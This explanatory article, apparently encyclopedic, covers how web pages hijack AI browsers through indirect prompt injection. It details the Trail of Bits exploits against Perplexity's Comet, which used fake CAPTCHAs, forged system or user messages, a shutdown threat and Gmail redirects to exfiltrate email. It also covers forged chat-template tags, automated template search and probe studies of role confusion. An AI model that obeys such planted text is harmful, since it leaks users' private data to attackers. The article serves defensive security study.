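# Data theft through web pages that imitate internal commands to AI browsers

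## How an AI browser reads a page and acts on it

An AI browser is a web browser or browser extension with a built-in language model that can read pages and act on them. Examples are Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the software clicks, types and moves between sites to carry it out, often in accounts the user is already logged in to. The model and the code around it are together called the browsing agent.

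AI browsers share a weakness because a language model receives its instructions and the text of a web page together, as one sequence. Anyone who controls some text on a page can therefore forge an internal command by making that text look like a message from the user, an order from the browser's maker or the result of a security check. If the model acts on it, the agent may open the user's mail, copy something private and send it to someone who has no right to it. Security researchers call that last step exfiltration.

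### One request, from the task panel to the answer

Suppose a user has an article open and types "summarise this page" into a task panel. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues found that the two open-source AI browsers and seven Chrome extensions they examined handle such a request in much the same way. The panel passes the request to a background process, which the browser keeps apart from the processes that draw web pages so that a malicious page can't tamper with the request. The background process builds a query and sends it over the network to the service that runs the language model. When the answer comes back, the background process carries out the operation the model has chosen, such as reading the page or entering text.

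At each step, the model reads the query as a single sequence of text, called the context, which contains far more than the user's three words. *BrowserAgent* (2025), a paper on a research system, reproduces the standing instructions for its model. They list what each query contains, which is the user's objective, a simplified version of the current page, the open tabs, the actions already taken and any relevant information found so far. The instructions also list the available actions, such as clicking on an element with a given number.

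The model only produces text, so the surrounding software has to carry out its actions. When the task needs an action, the model writes a tool call, a short structured line that names an operation and its details. In an example from Vardanyan (2025), *Building Browser Agents*, the model calls "type" with the element reference 39 and the words to enter. The software parses the call, finds element 39 and types the words. It then observes the page again, adds what it finds to the context and runs the model once more. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes browsing agents in general as repeating this loop of observing and acting. The loop stops when the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

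A request to "summarise this page" may take only two turns of the loop: the model requests the page's text, the software adds it to the context, and the model writes the summary. Booking a trip takes many more turns and involves several sites. Vardanyan explains that some agents keep every page they have read in the context, while others compress the history because long histories are slow and costly and make the model lose track of what matters. In an agent that keeps everything, a sentence from the first page is still part of the input when the model chooses its tenth action.

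### Roles and the order of authority

The context is one continuous run of text, so the software puts role tags around each piece to show its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses five roles: system (standing instructions from the product's makers), user, assistant (the model's replies), the model's own reasoning, and tool (whatever comes back from an operation). Each model's chat template, a fixed format, determines which special tokens serve as its tags. Web pages fetched by the agent normally arrive in the tool role.

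Roles also differ in authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, assigns every piece of text a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

| Level, highest first | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules that nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages |
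| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds a product on the model |
| User | Instructions from the person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults that give way to cues in the conversation |
| None | Tool output, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text, images and attachments |

Under this scheme, the model should treat an instruction on a web page as information about what the page contains, not as a command it must follow. Similarly, a clerk who opens a letter demanding £500 doesn't have to pay just because the letter demands it.

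Users can authorize an AI to follow instructions in outside text, sometimes without saying so. For example, OpenAI notes that someone who asks a coding assistant for a new feature expects it to respect the instructions in the project's README file. OpenAI therefore asks the model to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and check with the user where a mistake could do serious damage. Browsing agents must face such decisions constantly, since a user who wants a form completed wants the agent to follow the form's directions. Even as written, then, the policy relies on the model's judgement of what the user would want to separate instructions from data, and an attacker can write text to sway that judgement.

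The labels are also somewhat loose. OpenAI defines the user role partly as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model", so a developer may paste page text into a user message, where its tag carries authority. OpenAI advises developers to put this text in specially marked blocks, or at least in a data format such as JSON. Even when the application sets the correct tag, the model has to learn in training to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document, and Ye and colleagues found that models often infer the source of a text from how it sounds, regardless of its tag.

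### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is any attack in which text with little or no authority takes control of a model. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in 2022, naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that both attacks come from mixing trusted and untrusted content.

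In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, for example as a user who imitates a system message to get around the product's rules. In indirect prompt injection, which Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described in 2023, the attacker leaves instructions in a page, an email or a document, and someone else's agent reads them during a legitimate task. Willison would prefer to keep the term "prompt injection" for cases where trusted and untrusted content mix, and to call a user's own tricks jailbreaking. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the user's message impersonates a more privileged role. The dispute matters little for data theft through a browser, because the user is the victim and the attack is indirect by any definition.

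*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, by the browser maker Brave, attributes prompt injection to an architecture in which instructions and outside data share one context with no reliable boundary between them, whether the model runs in the cloud or on the user's computer. OpenAI also considers a full solution unlikely, as Iqbal notes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026).

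### The forms in which a page reaches the model

An AI browser gives its model a representation of the page instead of the on-screen layout a person sees. The choice of representation affects which of an attacker's words reach the model.

The simplest way for an AI browser to read a page is as text, either the bare words or the HTML, the code that describes the page to the browser. Raw HTML is bulky. Vardanyan, who runs a company that makes a browsing agent, shows an online form in which a single "Total Weight (kg)" box takes up more than 100 lines.

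An accessibility snapshot is more compact. It uses the outline of each page that browsers already maintain for screen readers and other assistive software, which lists the role and label of every button, link and text box. The weight field takes up only two entries, a heading and a text box, each with a reference number that the model can use in a tool call. The method depends on websites labelling their controls properly, and many do not.

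The third option is to give the model a screenshot, and the model responds with the position to click. Vardanyan reports that models often miss small targets, such as the 24-pixel day cells in a calendar. Some systems help by drawing numbered boxes over the clickable elements, which works unless the boxes overlap. Many agents combine a screenshot with structured text.

These forms also differ in how much of the page they show the agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent that works from screenshots may have to scroll to see a button low on the page, while an agent that works from a text version may already have the button in its context. The same is true of an attacker's sentence at the bottom of a long page. The text version can also include white text on a white background, which a person can't see.

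Researchers measure such differences by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, collected injected instructions from real websites, drew a sample of 100 and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms, giving 1,300 runs per form. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs on plain text, 1.1% on HTML, 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% on the raw server response with its technical headers.

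Khodayari and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of markup, which often reveals that a sentence was hidden from human readers. Once the software strips the markup away, the sentence looks like any other. HTML and raw responses seem safer than they are partly because 20.3% and 25.8% of their runs, respectively, ended in errors when long inputs exceeded some models' context limits. The snapshot allows a better comparison with plain text because only 3.5% of its runs ended in errors, and attacks still succeeded less than a third as often as they did with plain text.

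These percentages are all low, but they come from models that could only summarise, not act, and most of the instructions were static strings that nobody had adapted to a particular agent. The studies also define success differently. Khodayari and colleagues counted any answer that followed the injected text, whereas Ye and colleagues tested a working agent and counted an attack only if the agent uploaded a private file to a remote server. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, so an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. Vardanyan considers even 1% unacceptable for an agent with access to a user's bank, email and company systems.

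### Origins and the same-origin policy

Flattening a page into text or a picture also discards the browser's record of where each part came from. In the model's context, an advertisement and the site's own checkout button become the same kind of text. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 third parties per site among the top thousand sites.

A web page's origin is the scheme, host name and port of its address. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* illustrates this with two pages on example.com, one loaded over http and the other over https. They share a host, but the browser treats them as separate origins, (http, example.com, 80) and (https, example.com, 443). The same-origin policy stops a script from one origin reading data that belongs to another. Its details vary between browser features, but its purpose is always to let people visit untrusted sites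 without endangering their sessions on legitimate ones. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) gives the example of a user who has attacker.com open in one tab and bank.com in another. The attacker's page can read neither the bank's page nor the cookies stored for it.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but a browsing agent with full powers works more like the user. It can read the bank's page with the user's login, and it can carry text from one tab to another because tasks often require it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that where an agent can read across origins, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Other safeguards assume that a person is operating the browser. Browsers block pop-ups until the user clicks something, and they ask before a site may use the camera. Iqbal observes that such checks lose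 their basis when an agent does the clicking.

### The three conditions for theft

A successful injection can lead to data theft when three conditions hold, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker can influence, and it can send that data to the outside world. An agent that lacks any one of these may still misbehave, but it cannot send the user's private data to an outsider.

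An AI browser that acts in the user's sessions meets all three conditions in normal use. Its logged-in accounts give it access to private data. Any page, comment, advertisement or incoming email may contain hostile text. It can also send data out, because browsers work by sending requests to servers. Visiting an address sends that address to the server, so an agent can leak a password reset code by opening a link that contains the code. Submitting a form or loading an image can also leak data.

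Willison advises avoiding the combination because nobody yet knows a fully reliable way to prevent these attacks. The developer of a narrow tool can sometimes do this without losing much, for instance by denying a document assistant network access. An AI browser loses more, since an agent without logins cannot do tasks in the user's accounts, and one that may open only trusted pages can hardly browse. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026 and found that those from Brave, Microsoft and Mozilla had more limited agent features but stronger security. ChatGPT Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini gave their agents wider powers but carried greater risk. The two researchers warned most strongly against Claude for Chrome, which could insert its own scripts into web pages.

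## How a web page imitates an internal command

To use a browsing agent's powers, an attacker has to get the model to treat page text as an order, even though text from web pages ranks lowest in the hierarchy of roles. One way is to make the text look as if it came from a source with more authority. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (February 2026) describes several such imitations in detail. Perplexity had hired the security firm to attack its Comet browser before launch, and the tests took place in April 2025.

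Trail of Bits first mapped where Comet kept its data. The user's computer held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connected the two by letting it fetch web addresses, control the browser and search the history. Anyone who could influence its tool calls could therefore reach the user's private data. The firm then built five exploits. In each, the user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

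### Four kinds of imitation

Trail of Bits sorted its methods into four techniques by what the injected text imitated. The simplest was to write directions for summarising the page. Comet's agent often followed them, which is sometimes reasonable because ordinary pages contain directions that matter to a summary, such as a note that the article continues at another address. The injected text only has to look relevant to the user's request, so the attacker doesn't need to hide that it comes from the page.

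A web page can also disguise its instructions as a security check. Browsing agents often encounter CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs, and can't continue until they get past them. Trail of Bits found that Comet's agent was more likely to follow an instruction if it looked like part of a CAPTCHA, a "validator" or some other security measure.

Fake system messages and fake user requests imitate sources that have authority over the model. Trail of Bits labelled a passage as a system instruction or a user message and enclosed it between bracketed lines like those a program might use to mark where a message begins and ends. The brackets did not change the role the software assigned to the text, but the agent often acted on it anyway.

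| Exploit | What the page text imitated | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | A security check | Copy the text of another page and submit it for verification |
| Fragments | Directions for summarising | Collect three pieces of an article and send them to an address that joins them |
| Fragments with a warning | Directions for summarising and a system message | The same, under threat of being shut down |
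| Security validator | A security check and a system message | Submit the text of two pages for validation before summarising |
| User impersonation | A user request and directions for summarising | Go to a second page and follow the steps there |

Trail of Bits found many of the techniques particularly effective when combined. Its audit showed that each exploit worked but did not report success rates.

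Attackers use similar imitations on live websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 38,675 pages with injections. Of these, 32,187 contain text from live sites that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers, from Perplexity and two American universities, gave each page one label for its injection's method of persuading the agent. Role manipulation was the largest category, with 9,672 pages, a quarter of the total. The older kind of injection, which orders the model to ignore its previous instructions, appeared on 4,180 pages. Fake verification requests accounted for 788 pages, forged delimiters (the marks that separate one message from another) for 212 and fake policy updates for 197.

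Role manipulation's share of the distinct injections from live sites also rose, from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are only a rough guide to what attackers do, because each page has a single label even if its injection combines several techniques, as most of the Comet exploits did. Pages from live sites also entered the collection only if a classifier or one of 25 text patterns flagged them, so an imitation that got past both would be missing.

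### From a request for a summary to the inbox

The fake CAPTCHA exploit began when the user opened the attacker's page and asked for a summary. The software added the page's text to the context, including a notice about an abuse prevention system. According to the notice, the agent had to open an "abuse detection page", copy all its text and submit the copy for verification.

The agent opened the address in the notice. The server returned a redirect, a standard web response that sends the browser to another address. The browser followed it to Gmail, where the user was already logged in. When the agent next observed the page, it found the user's email instead of the text it was supposed to verify. It copied the email and submitted it to the attacker.

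Because of the redirect, the notice didn't have to mention Gmail. On its own, the instruction was a request to copy text from one page and submit it on another, and the agent encountered private data only after it had started the supposed check. The same-origin policy didn't prevent the theft, because the agent, not a script on the attacker's page, read the inbox. Blocking the agent from following redirects to other sites would stop this exploit, but many ordinary logins depend on such redirects.

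Trail of Bits also answered likely objections in the notice, claiming that the check was standard industry practice, that the site would discard the data immediately and that various laws would prevent the site from storing it. An agent that refused would supposedly face a 24-hour lockout. Trail of Bits does not report trying the notice without these claims, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

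The simple fragments exploit worked without mentioning security. The attacker presented the page as an article split into three pieces, each at its own address, and gave a fourth address for joining them. The agent had to put the text of each piece into the fourth address. One piece's address redirected to Gmail, so when the agent opened the fourth address, the request sent the user's email to the attacker's server.

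In the security validator exploit, a forged system message announced a new policy requiring the agent to validate web content before summarising it. The agent encoded the text of the current page and of a "notice" page that redirected to Gmail, then submitted both to the attacker's server. The server returned a forged verdict that the content was safe, with 98% confidence, and the agent received this as the result of its own action.

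A user might notice nothing unusual after such an attack. Chen and colleagues tested an agent protected by a detector against attacks meant to change something in its workspace, such as a file or a message. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks, the agent also completed the user's legitimate task.

### A forged user who grants permission

The user impersonation exploit needed two pages. The first contained a message in the user's name. In it, the supposed user said they had asked for a summary of the wrong page, and told the assistant to go to another address and follow the summarising steps there. The supposed user also authorised the assistant to share sensitive personal information with the attacker's site. The steps on the second page led the assistant to open Gmail, collect the contents of all the emails and submit them to an address the attacker controlled.

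Trail of Bits compares this to privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited rights on a computer system to gain more. The comparison fits OpenAI's rules, which let a user authorise a model to follow instructions in outside text. A model that mistook the forged message on a web page for the user's own would therefore have grounds to follow the second page's instructions, and that earlier mistake is the decisive one.

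Splitting the attack across two pages also means that a check of either page alone will find only part of it. The first page contains a forged message granting permission, and the second contains a demand for private email that the permission makes look acceptable. The agent connects the two because the forged message stays in its context when it moves to the second page.

### A warning that needed its typing errors

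One version of the fragments exploit wrapped its directions in a forged system warning. According to the warning, the agent might be shut down for poor performance, and its continued existence depended on completing the task. Trail of Bits accidentally misspelled three words in the first draft, and the exploit worked. When the testers corrected the spelling, the agent identified the warning as fraudulent and did not act on it, so the firm concluded that the exploit needed the typos.

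Changing the text without changing its meaning was enough to determine whether Comet's agent obeyed, so the agent's ability to recognise the forgery depended on surface details. Seeing an agent reject one attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist similar ones, since the attacker can try again with different spelling.

The result comes from one passage and one pre-release version of Comet, so it does not show that misspelled attacks work better in general. Trail of Bits also does not report how many times it ran each draft. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so a handful of runs could mislead. No one knows why the typos helped. One guess is that the clean version looked more like examples of prompt injection in the model's training data. The opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because people often take spelling mistakes as a sign of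 fraud.

Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that an attack's success depends on how the attacker presents it. They tested injections from their collection on seven models, with 1,024 tasks for each. In their original form, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. They then had other language models revise each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. The revisions could change the text's format and position as well as its wording, so wording may not account for the whole increase.

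### Perplexity's response

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said that the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch" and that Trail of Bits' threat modelling now informs its security testing. The five exploits may well have stopped working, but Comet remained open to attacks of the same kind. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, described another indirect prompt injection flaw in Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. Their diagnosis, which Willison (2025) quotes in a post of the same title, was that when a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's instructions. In a system built that way, a forged user message is hard to tell from a genuine one, because the genuine one carries no reliable mark.

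Perplexity said that it had worked with Brave to fix the flaw. Two months later, Brave found that attackers could also inject instructions through screenshots, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. In a post on its defences published on 22 October 2025, Perplexity's security team acknowledged that malicious prompt injection remained unsolved. The company's researchers also released a collection of test attacks embedded in realistic web pages, described in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025). Perplexity's defences now treat all web content as untrusted and include a detector that checks it, as The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* explains.

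Trail of Bits considers the weakness common to AI agents that can control a browser and access logged-in sessions. It advises developers to give an agent only the permissions it needs, and to keep system prompts, user input and external content at separate levels of trust. Chat templates are meant to mark those levels, but attackers can forge the templates too.

### Forging the chat template

The bracketed lines in the Comet exploits only resembled role tags, but an attacker can also copy the real tags. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. A chat template reserves extra tokens for structure. For example, one might open a turn in the conversation, just before the role's name, and another might close it.

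If a web page contains the characters that spell one of these reserved tokens, the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers, may turn them into the reserved number. The model then receives the same input as if the browser's own software had ended the page text and started a message from the user. If the tokenizer instead splits the characters into ordinary tokens, the model receives different numbers, but the text still resembles a role tag. Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, attribute the weakness to the lack of strict isolation between the tokens that control a conversation and those that make up its content.

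In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) measured how much forged tags add to an attack. They placed four versions of each injection in the text that a tool returned to the agent. The plain version was a demand to ignore earlier instructions, followed by the attacker's order. The tagged version put the same demand in system tags and the same order in user tags. For the other two versions, they had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn conversation in which a user and an assistant gradually agree that the order is necessary, then inserted it once as plain text and once with forged tags around every turn. An attacker who writes a web page can't normally converse with the agent, but an invented dialogue lets them build a case over several turns in a single piece of text.

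The experiments covered six models with public templates and two standard sets of tests. AgentDojo simulates tasks in services such as Slack, travel booking and banking, while InjecAgent covers harmful actions and data theft. The table gives Chang and colleagues' attack success rates on AgentDojo, in per cent.

| Model | Plain order | Order with forged tags | Plain dialogue | Dialogue with forged tags |
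|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-oss | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama-4 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |

On AgentDojo, the attacker's order succeeded an average of 5.18% of the time without forged tags and 32.05% with them. On InjecAgent, the averages were 15.13% and 45.90%. Since the order's wording stayed the same, the tags must account for the difference. The effect of the dialogue varied more, making the tagged attack much stronger against GLM-4.5 but weaker against Kimi-K2.

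The tags made the least difference to Grok-2 on InjecAgent, where success rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because Grok-2's template separates the roles only lightly, so copied tags have less effect. If they are right, a template that marks roles more clearly also makes forged tags more effective.

The forged tags also disrupted the user's own work. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of legitimate AgentDojo tasks without an attack, 50.9% when the attacker's command was untagged, and 28.3% when it had the forged tags.

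An attacker doesn't always need to know which template the target uses. The templates of commercial models are often secret, so Chang and colleagues tried tags from open models on three of them. On AgentDojo, tags from GPT-oss, OpenAI's open model, raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. Against Grok-3, tags from Grok-2 raised it from 8.2% to 37.0%. The most effective tags against Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the rate only from 8.2% to 10.3%. Among the open models, borrowed tags worked better the more closely they resembled the target's own. An attacker who knows nothing about the target can also wrap the order in several templates at once, which worked better than the plain order on all three models the researchers tested.

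### Searching for templates automatically

Chang and colleagues copied existing templates, whereas Deng and colleagues wrote a program, Phantom, that searches for new ones. Each forgery Phantom produces combines text that appears to end the current tool result, an invented reply from the assistant and an invented request from the user. The model's context then contains an exchange that never took place.

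The researchers started with 78 standard templates and had language models rewrite them into 3,833 variants. Simple rules then altered details such as spacing, capital letters and the type of bracket, producing more than 20,000 templates in total. Testing them all on a commercial agent would be slow and expensive, so the team trained a small model to represent each template as a short list of numbers, with similar templates getting similar numbers. An optimisation method could then use the scores of templates already tested to choose which numbers to try next, and the small model turned those numbers back into a template.

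The score came from a harmless counting exercise. The researchers told the target model to number its replies. After the first reply, they gave it a document containing the candidate template, which included a forged assistant reply numbered two. The model would number its next answer three if it had accepted the forged reply as part of the conversation, and two if it had not. The exercise tests only whether the model mistakes the source of the text, not whether it would then carry out a harmful order.

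On AgentDojo, the best templates achieved an average success rate of 79.76% against agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Flash. Unmodified public templates reached 54.09%, an injection in ordinary language 39.86% and ChatInject 38.46%. ChatInject had far outperformed plain text in the paper that introduced it, but the two studies used different models and different plain-text attacks, and Deng and colleagues gave ChatInject the same message as their own method. Even so, the result suggests that forged tags are not automatically more effective than a well-worded message. The tags have to suit the target, and an automated search can find ones that do.

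Deng and colleagues also tested 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company and found 70 vulnerabilities. In a separate case, they put a forged template in the comment sections of popular web pages. Agentbay, an agent that operates desktops on Alibaba Cloud, read the comments while summarising one of these pages. The injected text took over the agent and gave the researchers full control of the desktop. The company later confirmed the flaw.

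### Removing or escaping the reserved tokens

An obvious countermeasure is to strip or escape role tags in page text. Stripping deletes any string that matches a tag. Escaping leaves the string in place but makes the tokenizer treat it as ordinary characters, so nothing on a web page can produce a reserved number. Software protects databases from SQL injection in a similar way, by marking whatever a user types as data so that the database never runs it as a command.

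Escaping is useful because it lets only the browser's own software produce a genuine role tag, but it protects a language model less than it protects a database. A database follows fixed rules, so a correctly escaped string can't become a command. A model has learned from examples that certain patterns signal a change of speaker, and it may respond to any text that resembles those patterns closely enough.

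Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They selected attacks that succeeded with a forged template and failed without one, altered the tags, and measured how likely the model was to begin the tool call the attacker wanted. With intact tags, the probability was 100%. When the researchers split the reserved tokens into ordinary characters, as escaping would do, it was still 99.99%. It fell to 46.29% when they replaced the angle brackets with their HTML codes, and to 0.05% when they removed the brackets. The model was evidently responding to the shape of a tag, whether or not the tag was encoded as a reserved token. The test covered one small model and a selected set of attacks, so it cannot establish how other models behave, but it does show that escaping can fail almost completely.

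Chang and colleagues tried to defeat stripping, which usually relies on exact matches, by randomly deleting, replacing or inserting characters in the forged tags. These changes affected about 10% of each template, and the altered attacks still succeeded more often than plain text on all three models tested. When the researchers instead substituted look-alike characters from other alphabets, success against GPT-oss fell from 51.4% to 0.3%, the same rate as for the plain-text order, and the other two models showed a similar drop. A forged tag therefore has to resemble the real one in the model's representation of the text, regardless of how it looks to a person. A filter would need to catch everything the model might take for a tag, which is far more than the official list of tags.

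Filters can stop careless forgeries. Deng and colleagues tested one that removed tag-like strings from tool output in AgentDojo's office scenario. With Qwen3-Max, it cut the success rate of a standard public template from 53.25% to 14.29%, but that of the templates found by Phantom only from 67.53% to 41.56%. With GPT-4.1, the success rate of Phantom's templates barely changed, from 75.97% to 74.03%. A stricter filter could delete everything in angle brackets, but pages about programming are full of legitimate tags, which an agent needs to read to summarise the page for a user.

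Stripping or escaping tags would not have affected the fake CAPTCHA exploit against Comet, which relied on an ordinary-looking notice, or the simple fragments exploit, which consisted of directions for reading an article. Even a forged user message doesn't need brackets, because an attacker can write in plain English that the user has changed their mind. Ye and colleagues found that models often infer the source of a text from how it sounds, which suggests that such a sentence may sometimes be enough.

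## Why models obey text that sounds like a trusted source

Ye and colleagues argue that models identify who is speaking mostly from clues such as a passage's style, its vocabulary and any plain statement of who wrote it, rather than from role tags. A web page normally arrives with a tool tag, so a model that relied on tags alone would never mistake a sentence on the page for a request from the user. Ye and colleagues call this mistake role confusion. A model that makes it gives the passage the user's authority, even if a stranger wrote it.

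*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that even a two-layer model could read role tags correctly, because it only has to look back to the latest reserved token and read the role name after it. But training gives models little reason to learn this. In ordinary conversations, short requests come from users and blocks of structured data come from tools, so a model that judges by content is right almost as often as one that reads the tags. The two methods give different answers when an attacker writes a web page that sounds like a user.

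### How a role probe works

Ye and colleagues used probes to find out which role a model assigns to text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to identify one particular fact from a model's hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer, and it reflects that token and everything before it.

If such a probe were trained on ordinary conversations, it might learn to recognise the style of the text instead of the tag, because text in user tags nearly always sounds like a user. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of general web text, made five copies of each, and put each copy in a different role's tags. A snippet such as "Beginners BBQ Class!" appeared once as a system message, once as a user message, and so on. Because the words were identical, only the tags could make the copies' hidden states differ.

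The researchers ran all 1,250 copies through the model, discarded the hidden states of the tags themselves, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. For each role *r*, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state *h*, which is *s_r* = *w_r* · *h* + *b_r*. It then turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*s_r*) / Σ_*k* exp(*s_k*)

A token's Userness and Toolness are the probabilities for the user role and the tool role. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were absent from its training data.

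### Style against tags

The first experiment used a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85% on the probe for the reasoning role. When the researchers removed every tag, the score was 83%, and when they put the whole conversation in user tags, it was 85% again. The probe had learned only the effect of tags, yet it responded about as strongly to text that sounded like reasoning but lacked the reasoning tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents sounding like reasoning and being tagged as reasoning in the same way.

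They then measured the users' messages from 200 conversations in four models, first in user tags and then in tool tags, as in an injection.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

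Style outweighed the tags in every model. If the tags determined the perceived role, Userness in the third column would be close to zero. The tags did raise Toolness, from at most 5.3% to between 9.3% and 19.5%. Style had a weaker effect in a more realistic test, where the researchers hid a command and forged reasoning in a web page. Across 100 such attacks, the command averaged 51.1% Userness and 32.5% Toolness.

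Position also affects which role a model assigns to text. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the very start of the context scored close to 100% for the system role, while a genuine, correctly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had already found that models fine-tuned to tell system text from user text often relied on the type of task or on closeness to the beginning, instead of the role itself.

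### One command in 212 wrappers

Ye and colleagues tested whether a high Userness score affects what an agent does. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-20b and could use a command line. They asked it to summarise a web page that contained a command to find a file of passwords and keys and upload it to an outside server.

The researchers wrote 212 wrappers to go around the same command. Of these, 73 stated in plain words where the text came from, such as the user or a tool. Another 42 copied the message headers of other models' chat templates, 67 varied the format of such headers, and 30 were controls with no information about the source. The researchers measured Userness on the words of the command, excluding the wrapper and the rest of the page.

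Merely claiming a source for the command changed how the model represented it. Wrappers that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of wrappers but all of the top 5% by Userness. Across 1,000 attempted thefts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the lowest Userness group and 70% in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily in between.

Keeping the command fixed rules out several other explanations. In most comparisons of prompt injections, one attack asks for something more harmful than another or argues for it more persuasively. Here the request and its danger were the same in every wrapper, so a model that refused simply because it recognised an attempt to steal passwords should have refused about equally often in each.

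Userness predicted success even when Ye and colleagues used a regression to control for the role each wrapper declared. They ran it to check whether wrappers that mention the user are better attacks for some reason unrelated to perceived role. Among wrappers that declare the same role, they estimate that a rise of ten percentage points in userness multiplies the odds of a theft by about 1.8.

Forged reasoning, which imitates the model's own thinking, also made attacks much more successful. In a similar theft task, ordinary injections succeeded 0–2% of the time on most of the models tested and 26% on gpt-oss-20b. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rates to 56–70%. In a separate test with harmful questions, rewriting the forgeries in ordinary prose while keeping their argument cut average success from 61% to 10%, so the forgeries worked mostly because of their style.

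### Does the perceived role cause the obedience?

Userness may predict success without causing it. The security tester Owain Mogford raises this objection in a replication that used gpt-oss-20b and 16 harmful questions. His results were in the same direction as the original ones, but his attempts to establish the cause failed.

Mogford first tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's hidden states without changing the text. Steering that raised or lowered the probe's score for how much a passage resembled reasoning barely changed the attack's success rate. A pattern he had built to push the model towards compliance or refusal also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak. He then replaced the hidden states of successful forgeries with those of their reworded versions. The success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size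 lowered it just as much.

One of the paper's authors replied that the case for causation rests on the wrappers. Any hidden factor behind both Userness and success would have to vary with the real tags, respond to false claims about the source, and act before the model decides what to do. The author thinks any such factor is either the perceived role or part of it. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a wrapper influences the agent only by changing the perceived role. A wrapper might also, for example, make the command stand out from the rest of the page.

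In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) intervened more precisely, on small models from 2024. They presented the same sentence either as a request to carry out or as text to summarise, and trained a probe to tell the two uses apart. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

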